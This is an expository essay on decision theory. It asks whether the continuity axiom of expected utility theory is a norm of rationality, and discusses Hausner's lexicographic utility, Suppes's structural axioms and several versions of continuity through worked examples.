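# Is the Continuity Axiom of Expected Utility Theory a Requirement of Rationality?

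## What does the continuity axiom say, and what is left without it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome of an option a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model how people choose. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard that a rational agent's preferences ought to meet. Its defenders usually appeal to a theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, ranks options as if by expected utility. If every axiom is a requirement of rationality, then so is ranking options this way.

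The continuity axiom is one of four in the best-known list of axioms for expected utility theory. Roughly, it means that a lesser gain or loss can always outweigh a small enough chance of even the best or the worst outcome. Many people find this hard to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, the usual reason is that they cannot think of any chance of death, however small, that they would accept to win ten dollars.

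### Outcomes, lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z can themselves be lotteries, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with a single prize. An agent prefers X to Y when it ranks X strictly above Y, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, so an agent can have preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer it.

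The four axioms, in one line each:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery on X and Z is better than Y and some other one is worse.

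The theorem goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* first appeared in 1944. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a real number to each outcome so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

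In outline, the proof uses continuity to find a utility for each outcome. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with a best one B and a worst one W, and let Y be an outcome in between. Independence implies that the lotteries pB + (1−p)W get better as p rises. Continuity implies that some of them are worse than Y and some are better, so there is a cut-off value of p below which they are worse and above which they are better. The agent must be indifferent between Y and the lottery at the cut-off. If that lottery were better than Y, continuity (applied to the lottery, Y and W) would imply that some lottery with a lower p was also better than Y, which contradicts the definition of the cut-off. The same reasoning shows that it can't be worse. The cut-off probability is the utility of Y, on a scale from 0 for W to 1 for B.

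Independence then lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with the lottery on B and W that the agent ranks level with it. This leaves one overall chance of getting B, which equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Without continuity, the argument fails at its first step, because there may be no probability of getting B at which the agent ranks the lottery on B and W level with Y.

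### The Archimedean version

The one-line statement above is the Archimedean version of the axiom. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends it in this form: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that the agent prefers pX + (1−p)Z to Y and prefers Y to qX + (1−q)Z. (Other formulations exist, and whether they are equivalent is a separate question.) The words "strictly between" are essential. If p could be 1, the first condition would exclude nothing, because the lottery would just be X, which the agent already prefers to Y.

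The name "Archimedean" comes from a property of the real numbers. For any two positive numbers, however small the first and however large the second, enough copies of the first add up to more than the second, so no positive real number is infinitely small compared with another. The axiom applies this property to preferences, with probabilities as the multipliers.

Anyone who ranks lotteries by a real-valued expected utility satisfies the axiom automatically. Let X, Y and Z have utilities 10, 7 and 2. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z has expected utility 10p + 2(1−p), or 2 + 8p, and this equals 7 when p = 5/8. At any probability above 5/8 the lottery is better than Y; at any probability below, it is worse. In general the cut-off is

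p* = (u(Y) − u(Z)) / (u(X) − u(Z)),

and since u(Y) lies strictly between the other two, p* lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Making Z very bad does not change this. Suppose X is worth 2, Y is worth 1, and Z is worth minus one billion. The cut-off moves up towards 1 but stays below it, so the agent will still exchange Y for a chance at X once the chance of Z is below about one in a billion. An expected utility maximiser can therefore be extremely cautious about a disaster, but because the disaster's utility is a real number, the agent will accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for a likely better outcome.

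### Two candy bars, one candy bar, death

The standard counterexample deliberately uses trivial goods. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. Gustafsson credits the example to the economist Armen Alchian (1953), and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed a case with the same structure in *Games and Decisions* (1957). If X is two bars, Y is one bar and Z is death, the person prefers Y to pX + (1−p)Z for every p below 1. Half of the axiom holds, because many lotteries on X and Z are worse than Y, but the other half fails because none is better.

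An agent can refuse a one-in-a-million risk of death for a candy bar, or even a one-in-a-trillion risk, without violating the axiom in this way. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, illustrates this with a coin. Option A pays one dollar regardless. Under option B, someone flips a newly minted penny n times, and the agent is executed if every flip lands heads but receives two dollars otherwise. At a hundred flips, the chance of execution is about one in 10^30. Someone who picks A at a hundred flips may still be an expected utility maximiser with a very strong dislike of execution. An agent violates continuity only if they would pick A for every n, however large.

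The problem also appears when we try to assign a utility to one candy bar. If death has utility 0 and two candy bars have utility 1, then one candy bar must have a utility below 1, because it is worse than two. But it must also have a utility above every number less than 1, because it is better than every lottery that carries some risk of death, and no real number meets both conditions.

The opposite violation is to prefer pX + (1−p)Z to Y for every p above 0, so that even the smallest chance of X makes up for an almost certain drop from Y to Z. People often illustrate this with eternal bliss, but there are more ordinary examples. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe an investor who maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth and looks at other considerations only to choose between gambles that are equally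 likely to reach it. If the target is 10, this investor will exchange a sure 2 for a lottery that pays 10 with a probability of one in a billion and 1 otherwise.

Given the other axioms, an agent can violate continuity only by refusing every risk or chasing every chance. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Y and some lottery pX + (1−p)Z, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Then by independence and transitivity, a slightly higher probability of X gives a lottery better than Y and a slightly lower one gives a lottery worse than Y, which is all that continuity requires. So if continuity fails, the agent is not indifferent between Y and any such lottery. By completeness, each lottery is then either better or worse than Y, and because continuity fails, they are either all worse (the agent refuses every risk) or all better (the agent chases every chance).

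### Hausner's theorem

An agent who gives up continuity loses little of the structure that the theorem provides. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if the other axioms hold, with independence in a suitably strong form, the agent still ranks lotteries by expected utility, except that utilities are now vectors, or lists of numbers, and the agent compares them lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already briefly entertained lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) records.

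Lexicographic expected utility ranks lotteries the way a dictionary orders words, with expected utilities in place of letters. The agent has a first utility scale u₁, a second scale u₂, and perhaps more. It prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value on u₁. Only if the two lotteries tie exactly on u₁ does it compare them on u₂, and so on down the list. An agent with one scale is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, so "lexicographic agent" here means one whose preferences take at least two scales to represent.

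The theorem is false without the condition about the form of independence. Independence as stated above concerns strict preference. Fishburn explains that Hausner also assumed that mixing preserves indifference, so an agent indifferent between X and Y remains indifferent after mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. This extra condition follows from the others when continuity holds, but need not follow when continuity fails.

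Someone might always put minimising the risk of death first. If death is impossible, they don't care whether they get one candy bar or two, but if there is some risk of death, they break ties by choosing the higher chance of a second bar. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and the strict form of independence. Yet the person is indifferent between one bar and two, and prefers two once each is mixed with the same chance of death, which no list of utility scales can represent. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, rule out such preferences by stating independence as an "if and only if". Under their version, the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when it ranks their mixtures with a third lottery in the same order.

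Blume and colleagues sketch a proof for finitely many outcomes that makes it fairly intuitive why the result is a list of scales. With n outcomes, a lottery is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, since the other probabilities determine the last one. By independence, any blend of two directions that lead to better lotteries also leads to a better lottery, so the improving directions form a convex cone. A standard result in geometry then guarantees a flat surface through the tip of the cone, with every improving direction either along the surface or on one side of it. That surface fixes the first utility scale, which is constant along the surface and rises as one moves away from it on that side.

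If an agent satisfies continuity, we can choose the surface so that every improving direction leads off it, and the construction is finished. Otherwise, some improvements lie within the surface, where the first scale does not change. We then repeat the construction inside the surface, which has fewer dimensions, to get a second scale. The dimensions run out after at most n − 1 rounds, so there are always fewer scales than outcomes. The person with the candy bars faces three outcomes and needs exactly two scales. With infinitely many outcomes, the list of scales may be infinite, as Fishburn points out. Shakerinava and colleagues' version is for a finite list.

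As in the ordinary theorem, one can change the zero and the unit of each scale without changing the preferences they represent. Here one can also add any multiple of a higher-priority scale to a lower-priority one, because the agent uses the lower one only when options tie on the higher one, and tied options all receive the same addition. Adding a lower-priority scale to a higher-priority one would change the preferences.

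### A two-scale agent at work

Blume and colleagues give a model that suits a worked example, drawn from John Chipman's work on portfolio choice. An investor wants above all to avoid ruin and, subject to that, wants to be rich. On the first scale ruin counts 0 and every other level of wealth counts 1, so the expected value is simply the probability of avoiding ruin. On the second scale ruin counts −1 and any other outcome counts as the amount of wealth. Take three lotteries:

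| Lottery | First scale | Second scale | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wealth of 3 for certain | 1 | 3 | 2nd |
| B: wealth of 2 or 6, with probability 1/2 each | 1 | 4 | 1st |
| C: wealth of 100 with probability 0.99, ruin with probability 0.01 | 0.99 | 98.99 | 3rd |

A and B tie on the first scale, so the investor compares them on the second and prefers B. C is far better than both on the second scale, but the investor ranks it last because it is worse on the first. C stays last even if its chance of ruin falls to one in a billion, but moves to first place if that chance falls to zero. The continuity axiom gets its name from ruling out this kind of sudden change in ranking when probabilities change smoothly.

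The same structure can violate continuity in either of two ways, depending on where the middle outcome sits on the first scale. If it is level with the best outcome and above the worst, the agent refuses any gamble between those two, however unlikely the worst is. This investor does so with wealth of 100, wealth of 3 and ruin. If the middle outcome is level with the worst and below the best, the agent prefers any gamble that offers some chance of the best, however small. Suppose there were two grades of ruin, one slightly more comfortable than the other, which differed only on the second scale. The same aversion to ruin would then lead the investor to give up the certainty of the more comfortable ruin for a one-in-a-billion chance of escape, with the less comfortable ruin otherwise.

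A single scale with very large numbers can reproduce the investor's ranking of any finite collection of lotteries, but not of all lotteries. Suppose we give the first scale a weight of 10,000 and add the two scales together. A, B and C then score 10,003, 10,004 and 9,998.99, which matches the investor's ranking. But if the chance of ruin in C falls from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, C's score rises to about 10,009 and puts it first, while the investor still ranks it last. A larger weight only lowers the chance of ruin at which the rankings start to differ. With a weight of M, C overtakes A once the chance of ruin is below 97/(M + 101). This threshold is roughly one in ten thousand when M is one million, and it stays above zero however large M is.

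No other assignment of utilities would avoid this. Any real-valued u that puts wealth of 100 above wealth of 3, and wealth of 3 above ruin, has a cut-off p* below 1, by the formula given earlier. Gambling on 100 has the higher expected utility at every probability above p*, but the investor refuses the gamble at every probability below 1. The investor's ranking therefore differs from the expected-utility ranking over infinitely many lotteries.

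In fact, no real-valued function can represent the investor's preferences, even one that has nothing to do with expected utility. Fishburn proves the general result for lexicographic order on the plane, and a counting argument shows why it holds. For each probability r between 0 and 1, consider two lotteries: ruin with probability r and otherwise wealth of 2, or ruin with probability r and otherwise wealth of 3. The investor prefers the second, so a function that represented the preferences would give it a higher value, leaving a gap between the two values. Gaps for different values of r could not overlap, because the investor prefers both lotteries with the smaller r to both lotteries with the larger. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction, a ratio of whole numbers, that lay in no other gap. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many fractions.

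The investor's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the strong form of independence, and it weighs probabilities on each scale as expected utility theory prescribes. It departs from the theory only in refusing any increase in the chance of ruin, however large the gain in wealth. Expected utility theory can't represent this refusal, even with very large utilities. Is such an agent making a mistake?

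## Is continuity a norm of rationality or a technical assumption?

The investor in the last example makes a mistake only if continuity is an axiom that rational people must satisfy. Some axioms in decision theory constrain an agent's preferences, while others require the set of options to be rich enough for a theorem to hold. Having few options does not make anyone irrational, so axioms of the second kind are not norms. Continuity is of the first kind, although many authors call it "technical", which suggests the second. But an axiom can constrain preferences without being a norm of rationality.

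### Rationality axioms and structural axioms

The philosopher Patrick Suppes introduced this distinction in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956). He contrasted rationality axioms, which any rational and reflective person should satisfy, with structural axioms, which limit the situations to which a theory applies.

Transitivity is a clear case of a rationality axiom. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, used it as his example of an axiom that holds anywhere and at any time. It does not depend on the number of options. If someone's ranking of ten jobs is transitive and four of the jobs disappear, the ranking of the other six is still transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments that people who violate transitivity go wrong. The first is that someone who ranks B at least as high as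 A, and C at least as high as B, but prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. The second, from John Broome, is that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

The standard example of a structural axiom comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them, along with utilities, from preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. His sixth axiom, P6, applies whenever an agent prefers one act to another. For any outcome X, however good or bad, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that replacing either act's outcome with X in that event would not change the preference. P6 therefore requires infinitely many states, which one can divide as finely as one likes.

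Suppes had an example of someone who does not have them. A bread distributor must decide by ten in the evening how many loaves to order for the next day, and the profit depends on whether it rains:

| | Order 700 | Order 800 | Order 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

The distributor cannot satisfy P6 because there are only two states to consider. Suppes used the example to criticize one of his own structural axioms, which plays the same role as P6 by requiring that, for any two decisions, there be another halfway between them in value. He was reluctant to call the distributor irrational for having too few decisions available and preferred to say that the theory did not apply.

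Savage defended P6 as workable if there is a coin that the agent believes to be fair for any number of flips. The first flip divides "rain" into "rain and heads" and "rain and tails", and each further flip divides these events again. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, replied that coin flips are no help to a patient deciding whether to have major surgery, and that rationality does not require anyone to add a coin to their decision.

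### What does continuity say exists?

Continuity has some of the marks of a structural axiom. Suppes observed that structural axioms usually assert that something exists, and continuity asserts that there are probabilities at which certain lotteries are better or worse than Y. The proof uses continuity to assign a real number to each outcome, which suggests that the mathematician needs the axiom but the agent does not. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of expected utility theory takes propositions as the objects of preference, wrote about one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it". One might suspect that continuity is also there because the proof needs it.

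Continuity is stated as a claim that certain lotteries exist, but it is a claim about the agent's preferences. Similarly, the claim that every homeowner has a price asserts that a certain sum of money exists, but it is about homeowners, because the sums of money exist whether or not anyone will sell. Apart from the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the set of lotteries contains every mixture of any two of its members. This assumption is structural, and it guarantees that all the lotteries continuity mentions are already in the set, so the axiom only constrains how the agent ranks them. The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar can compare one bar with every lottery that offers two bars and some chance of death, and they rank all of these lotteries below the one bar.

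Gustafsson considers the worry that a requirement of rationality should not have implications for what exists. He replies that the lotteries need only exist as possibilities, not as concrete things someone could offer.

Suppes took a similar view of the Archimedean axiom in his 1956 system. Roughly, it says that if we keep halving the difference in value between two decisions, the result eventually becomes smaller than any other difference that matters to the agent. His axiom about halfway decisions guarantees that the halving is always possible. Without this guarantee, Suppes wrote, the Archimedean axiom would count as structural, presumably because it would itself require the halfway decisions to exist. With the guarantee, he regarded it as a rationality axiom. (He also described the guarantee as a very strong form of a continuity axiom from the economist Jacob Marschak, so he did not put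 everything resembling continuity on the same side. Marschak's axiom asserts that a probability exists, though, while the guarantee asserts that a further decision does.)

Measurement theory makes the same distinction for physical quantities such as length. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, consider a collection of rods. The Archimedean condition is that enough copies of any rod, however short, laid end to end, will reach the length of any other. A separate condition, which they call structural, is that whenever one rod is longer than another, the collection has a third rod short enough to fit in the difference. A collection with no short rods violates the structural condition. It would violate the Archimedean condition only if one rod were infinitely longer than another, which depends on the rods' lengths and not on how many rods are in the collection.

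The resemblance between continuity and P6 probably explains some of the confusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both axioms imply that adding a terrible outcome to the better option does not reverse a preference if the outcome is unlikely enough. But P6 can be violated in two different ways. The bread distributor violates it because there are only two kinds of weather to consider. The person with the candy bars violates it even if they can flip a coin as often as they like, because they still prefer one bar to an act that kills them if a thousand flips all land heads and otherwise gives them two bars. P6 therefore constrains both the world and the agent. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, the assumption about mixtures covers the constraint on the world, so continuity constrains only the agent.

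### Two formal tests

Suppes proposed two tests for whether an axiom is purely a matter of rationality. Under the first, an axiom that holds for a set of states must also hold for any subset of them. He compared this to an election, where one candidate's death should not affect how a voter ranks the others. P6 fails the test because no finite set of states is endlessly divisible.

Whether continuity passes depends on what we remove. If we remove some outcomes but keep every lottery on the remaining ones, continuity still holds, because any mixture of two remaining lotteries also remains. This is the closest parallel to Suppes's test, which removes states but keeps every event made up of the remaining states. An earlier version of the test, from his 1960 paper, lets us remove options one at a time, and then continuity can fail. In the example above with utilities of 10, 7 and 2, the cut-off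 was 5/8. If we remove every lottery on X and Z except the one with even chances, no remaining lottery on X and Z is better than Y, even though the agent's preferences have not changed.

We can avoid this by rewording the axiom as a prohibition. When every lottery on X and Z is available, an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must not rank Y at least as high as every lottery that gives both X and Z a positive probability, and must not rank Y at least as low as every such lottery. For a complete preference over the full set of lotteries, this is equivalent to continuity. If some of the lotteries on X and Z are missing, it prohibits nothing, so removing options can never produce a violation. The existence claim in continuity therefore comes from how we usually write the axiom, and it is a poor guide to what kind of axiom continuity is.

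The second test requires an axiom to follow from the theorem's numerical representation. P6 fails because the distributor can assign a probability to rain and maximise expected profit while considering only two states. Continuity passes, as the formula for the cut-off p* showed. Suppes was willing to treat this test as necessary and sufficient for an axiom of pure rationality, in which case continuity would be one, like transitivity.

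Using this test to argue that continuity is a norm would be circular, because the test assumes that a rational agent's preferences can be represented by real numbers, and the dispute is about agents whose preferences cannot. If we took Hausner's lists of utilities as the intended representation, transitivity and independence would still pass the test, but continuity would fail. Suppes acknowledged that one might find the test unsatisfactory because it relies on something external to the axioms. The test is good for detecting axioms like P6, which add an assumption that the representation does not need.

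So continuity is not a structural axiom, at least when the set of lotteries is as rich as the theorem assumes. But rationality may still not require it, because an axiom can constrain an agent's preferences without being a norm. For example, it is useful to assume that investors prefer more money to less, but as Gustafsson remarks, freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. Continuity might be a similar assumption, true of many agents and convenient for the theorist, which agents can violate without being irrational.

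### What authors mean by "technical"

Authors who call continuity technical often seem to mean that it is convenient. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which presents a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, calls it "perhaps the most technical axiom" but still lists it among the fundamental axioms of rational choice. The details of such an axiom can matter a great deal. Li's version also applies when the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and then requires some lottery on X and Z to be better than Y, and hence better than X. No expected utility maximiser who prefers X to Z can satisfy this. Only agents who are indifferent between all lotteries satisfy Li's axioms as written.

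In his post *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong asks which violations of the axioms leave an agent open to exploitation, and he assumes continuity, calling it "a technical assumption". This was right for his purposes, since, as he later noticed, he could drop continuity from his results by stating independence slightly differently. But continuity is still essential to expected utility theory.

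Two comments below the post give reasons to think that continuity doesn't matter much. The first is that continuity rules out only lexicographic preferences. Hausner's theorem shows that this is correct given a suitable form of independence, but it just restates the question of whether anything is wrong with lexicographic preferences. The second is that a continuous theory can approximate a discontinuous one so closely that they agree in virtually all circumstances. This gives an economist a good reason to model the investor with a single scale and a very large penalty for ruin, but it doesn't give the investor a reason to start accepting small chances of ruin.

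A technical axiom can also have consequences for behaviour. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan 2021) discusses a theorem that the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg proved in 1941. It concerns an agent with continuous preferences over a connected set of options (roughly, one without gaps, like a line). If this agent can compare any two options and is never indifferent between different ones, its preferences must be transitive. David Schmeidler later proved a result in which continuity and transitivity lead to completeness. These theorems show that economists who adopted continuity for tractability were sometimes assuming more about behaviour than they realised. However, both theorems use a topological version of continuity, so they do not show that the Archimedean axiom has the same effects.

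A more defensible way to treat continuity as structural is to use it to restrict the outcomes that the theory covers. Suppes and the philosopher Donald Davidson assumed that all consequences were equally spaced in utility, and Suppes classed this assumption as structural even though it looks like a claim about preferences. Similarly, one could say that expected utility theory applies only to outcomes that do not differ infinitely in value for the agent. The investor could then maximise expected utility when choosing between levels of wealth, but the theory would not apply when ruin was possible.

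I find nothing incoherent in this position, but it gives up most of what philosophers want from the theorem.

It would not support expected utility theory in decisions that could lead to ruin or death, and for most people that includes nearly every decision.

### Could a richer set of options rescue continuity?

Defenders of structural axioms often reinterpret them as requirements on how an agent's preferences could develop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in applying this idea to completeness. Rational preferences can have gaps, but it must be possible to fill them without violating the other requirements. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, extends the defence to non-atomicity, an axiom much like P6. On this view, it is enough that an agent's preferences could extend to an endlessly divisible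 set of possibilities.

The bread distributor easily passes this test. Suppose the distributor prefers ordering 800 loaves to ordering 700 or 900. This makes sense for someone who cares only about expected profit and thinks the probability of rain is between 5/9 and 3/5. At a probability of 0.58, for example, the expected profits are $21.10 for 800 loaves, $21.00 for 700 and $20.99 for 900. We can add coin flips that are independent of the weather and rank every bet on rain and the flips by expected profit. The enlarged preferences satisfy P6 and agree with the original ones, so nothing was wrong with the original preferences.

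This defence does not work for every structural axiom. Joyce objects to a later theory of Fishburn's, which assumes that for any two events there is an act the agent would rather perform given the first event than given the second. If the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes, and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness, Joyce thinks no act would be better given the first, so there is no sensible larger set of options to extend the agent's preferences to.

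Continuity, by contrast, fails because of preferences the agent already has. The person with the candy bars ranks one bar above every lottery on two bars and death. An extension preserves existing comparisons, so these rankings still violate the axiom however many outcomes and lotteries we add. Someone with cyclic preferences is in the same position, since considering more options cannot remove the cycle.

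The defence can help an agent who has compared only some of the lotteries. Suppose someone has considered only risks of death of one in a million or more, and has refused to take any of them for a second candy bar. We can extend these preferences to satisfy continuity by having the person accept risks below, say, one in a billion. But if they have refused risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end, no such extension exists, because any cut-off we choose will be above some risk they have already refused.

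No real-valued expected utility could represent the person's preferences even if we added lotteries with infinitely small probabilities. The person could then accept an infinitely small risk of death, but these probabilities would not be real numbers, as ordinary probabilities are, and the person would still refuse every ordinary risk. Anyone who thinks rationality requires continuity therefore has to argue that something is wrong with the preferences themselves.

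### What could make continuity a norm?

Continuity may be plausible enough to need no further argument, but an appeal to its plausibility is unlikely to persuade anyone who finds the investor reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes continuity as a compelling constraint, though one with detractors, and suggests that it makes an agent's evaluations "appropriately sensitive" to probabilities. Yet the investor responds to even the slightest change in the chance of ruin, and the two sides disagree about whether this is the appropriate kind of sensitivity.

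An argument that violating continuity leads to losses would depend less on intuition. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires continuity and defends this with what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", similar in structure to one that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1998. Gustafsson acknowledges that this argument is weaker than those he gives for the other three axioms, which he claims are full money-pump arguments.

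Continuity might also follow from judgements the agent already accepts. Most people will take a small risk of a slightly worse outcome for a good chance of a slightly better one. If a long enough series of such judgements, together with the other axioms, implied that some risk of death was worth taking for a candy bar, people who accepted them all but refused every such risk would be contradicting themselves. This argument would not apply to someone who rejected one of the judgements, so it would show only that continuity is required of people who accept them all.

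Finally, violating continuity might lead to choices that are absurd in themselves. An agent who values one outcome infinitely more than another would pay any finite amount for the tiniest increase in the chance of getting it. Gustafsson describes this behaviour as fanatic, but grants that infinite differences in preference might justify it. To call it irrational anyway, one would have to claim that some things are not worth caring about that much, which goes beyond the consistency that decision theorists usually require of preferences.

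## Do all versions of the axiom ask for the same thing?

"Continuity" refers to several different conditions. Most of them are equivalent for an agent who satisfies the other three axioms in full and faces finitely many outcomes, so textbooks can use any of these. But they are no longer equivalent when an agent's preferences are incomplete or satisfy only a weaker form of independence. The strongest conditions also exclude some ordinary expected utility maximisers. Anyone who claims that rationality requires continuity therefore needs to specify which condition they mean.

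### Conditions on lotteries

When an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the Archimedean version requires one lottery on X and Z that is better than Y and another that is worse. Solvability requires one that is exactly as good as Y. The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar violates solvability, because no gamble on two bars and death is as good to them as one bar. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022) explain in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* that measurement theorists class solvability as a structural axiom, because it asserts that certain equations have solutions. This classification has some merit, since an agent can violate solvability through no fault of their own. Suppose the probabilities in all available lotteries were rational numbers, and an expected utility maximiser would find a lottery exactly as good as Y only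 if its probability of X were 1/√2, an irrational number. No available lottery would be exactly as good as Y, but some would be slightly better and others slightly worse, so the agent would still satisfy the Archimedean version.

Mixture continuity comes from a 1953 paper by Israel Herstein and John Milnor. For any three lotteries X, Y and Z, it requires the set of probabilities p at which pX + (1−p)Y is at least as good as Z to be closed, meaning that the set contains every limit of probabilities in it. The set at which pX + (1−p)Y is at most as good as Z must also be closed. So if the lottery is at least as good as Z for every p above 0, it must also be at least as good when p is 0. The person with the candy bars violates this condition too, because a lottery between two bars and death is worse than one bar whenever the probability of two bars is below 1, but not when it is 1.

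Topological continuity extends the same idea from straight lines to the whole space of options. If a series of lotteries gets closer and closer to some lottery L, and each of them is at least as good as Y, then L must be at least as good as Y, and likewise for "at most as good". The series may approach L along a curve, which makes a difference. Uyanik and Khan discuss a function that Angelo Genocchi and Giuseppe Peano published in 1884:

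f(x, y) = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0.

Suppose an agent ranks the points of a plane by f. Along any straight line into the origin, f falls smoothly to 0, so the agent satisfies mixture continuity. Along the curve x = y², f equals 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 0, so the agent violates topological continuity.

For complete and transitive preferences, topological continuity implies mixture continuity, which implies both solvability and the Archimedean version. Mixture continuity implies solvability for the following reason. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as Y when p is 1, and at most as good when p is 0. Every p from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of these two sets, the "at least as good" set or the "at most as good" set. By mixture continuity, both sets contain all their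 limits, so they can't cover the whole interval without overlapping. At any p where they overlap, the lottery is exactly as good as Y.

Without independence, none of these implications holds in reverse. Solvability does not even imply the Archimedean version unless, whenever the agent prefers one option to another, some third option ranks between them. The Archimedean version does not imply solvability either, although Ghosh and colleagues' counterexample is an odd ranking that treats rational and irrational numbers differently.

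Independence removes almost all of these differences. As explained earlier, when independence holds, indifference between Y and some lottery on X and Z guarantees the Archimedean version, so solvability implies the Archimedean version. The cut-off argument in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof shows that the Archimedean version also implies solvability. Either condition then leads to an expected utility representation. Expected utility is a probability-weighted sum, so it changes continuously as the probabilities change. With finitely many outcomes, the agent therefore satisfies the mixture and topological versions as well.

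### An agent who only wants a chance

Stuart Armstrong devised an example that shows how much depends on the form of independence. An agent cares only about having some chance of becoming heavyweight boxing champion of the world. He gives a lottery the value 1 if it offers any such chance, however small, and 0 otherwise, so a one-in-a-billion chance is as good to him as a certainty.

His preferences are complete and transitive because they follow a numerical score. They satisfy the Archimedean version vacuously, because it applies only when an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. That takes three levels of preference, and he has two. They satisfy solvability for the same reason. But they violate mixture continuity. If X makes him champion for certain and Y gives him no chance, then pX + (1−p)Y is as good as X for every p above 0 and worse than X when p is 0.

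Independence comes in a weak form and a strict form. In the weak form, if X is at least as good as Y, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. The agent satisfies this because a mixture's score is the higher of its two parts' scores. The strict form, which is the axiom as stated at the outset, also requires mixing to preserve strict preference. The agent violates this because he prefers some chance of the title to none, but when each is mixed with a lottery that already offers a chance of it, he is indifferent between the two mixtures.

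Armstrong first presented the example as a case of what can go wrong without continuity, and believed that it satisfied the other axioms. Whether it does depends on which theorem's axioms we use. *Expected utility, independence, and continuity* (Ozbek 2023) points out a trade-off between the two classic theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's needs only the Archimedean version of continuity, but requires full independence. Herstein and Milnor's needs mixture continuity, but its independence condition is much weaker: if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, he remains indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a third. Armstrong's agent satisfies this weaker condition. So he fails to be an expected utility maximiser because he violates independence under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and because he violates continuity under Herstein and Milnor's.

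Now suppose he prefers certainty of the title to a mere chance, and a mere chance to none, but still treats all chances strictly between 0 and 1 alike. Solvability holds, because any lottery that mixes certainty of the title with no chance of it is exactly as good as an even chance. The Archimedean version fails, because no such lottery is better than an even chance.

| Agent | Archimedean | Solvability | Mixture continuity | Strict independence |
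|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won't risk death for a second candy bar | Violates | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |
| Wants some chance of the title (two levels) | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Also values certainty of the title (three levels) | Violates | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |

Only the example of the person with the candy bars tests continuity itself. The would-be champion is indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of the only thing he cares about, and strict independence is enough to rule out that indifference.

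### How little continuity a theorem needs

Ozbek proves two theorems that extend the trade-off. One assumes a strong continuity condition, in which both lotteries in a comparison may change with p. Under this condition, independence only has to cover even-chance mixtures: if ½X + ½Z is at least as good as ½Y + ½Z, the same must hold when any other lottery replaces Z.

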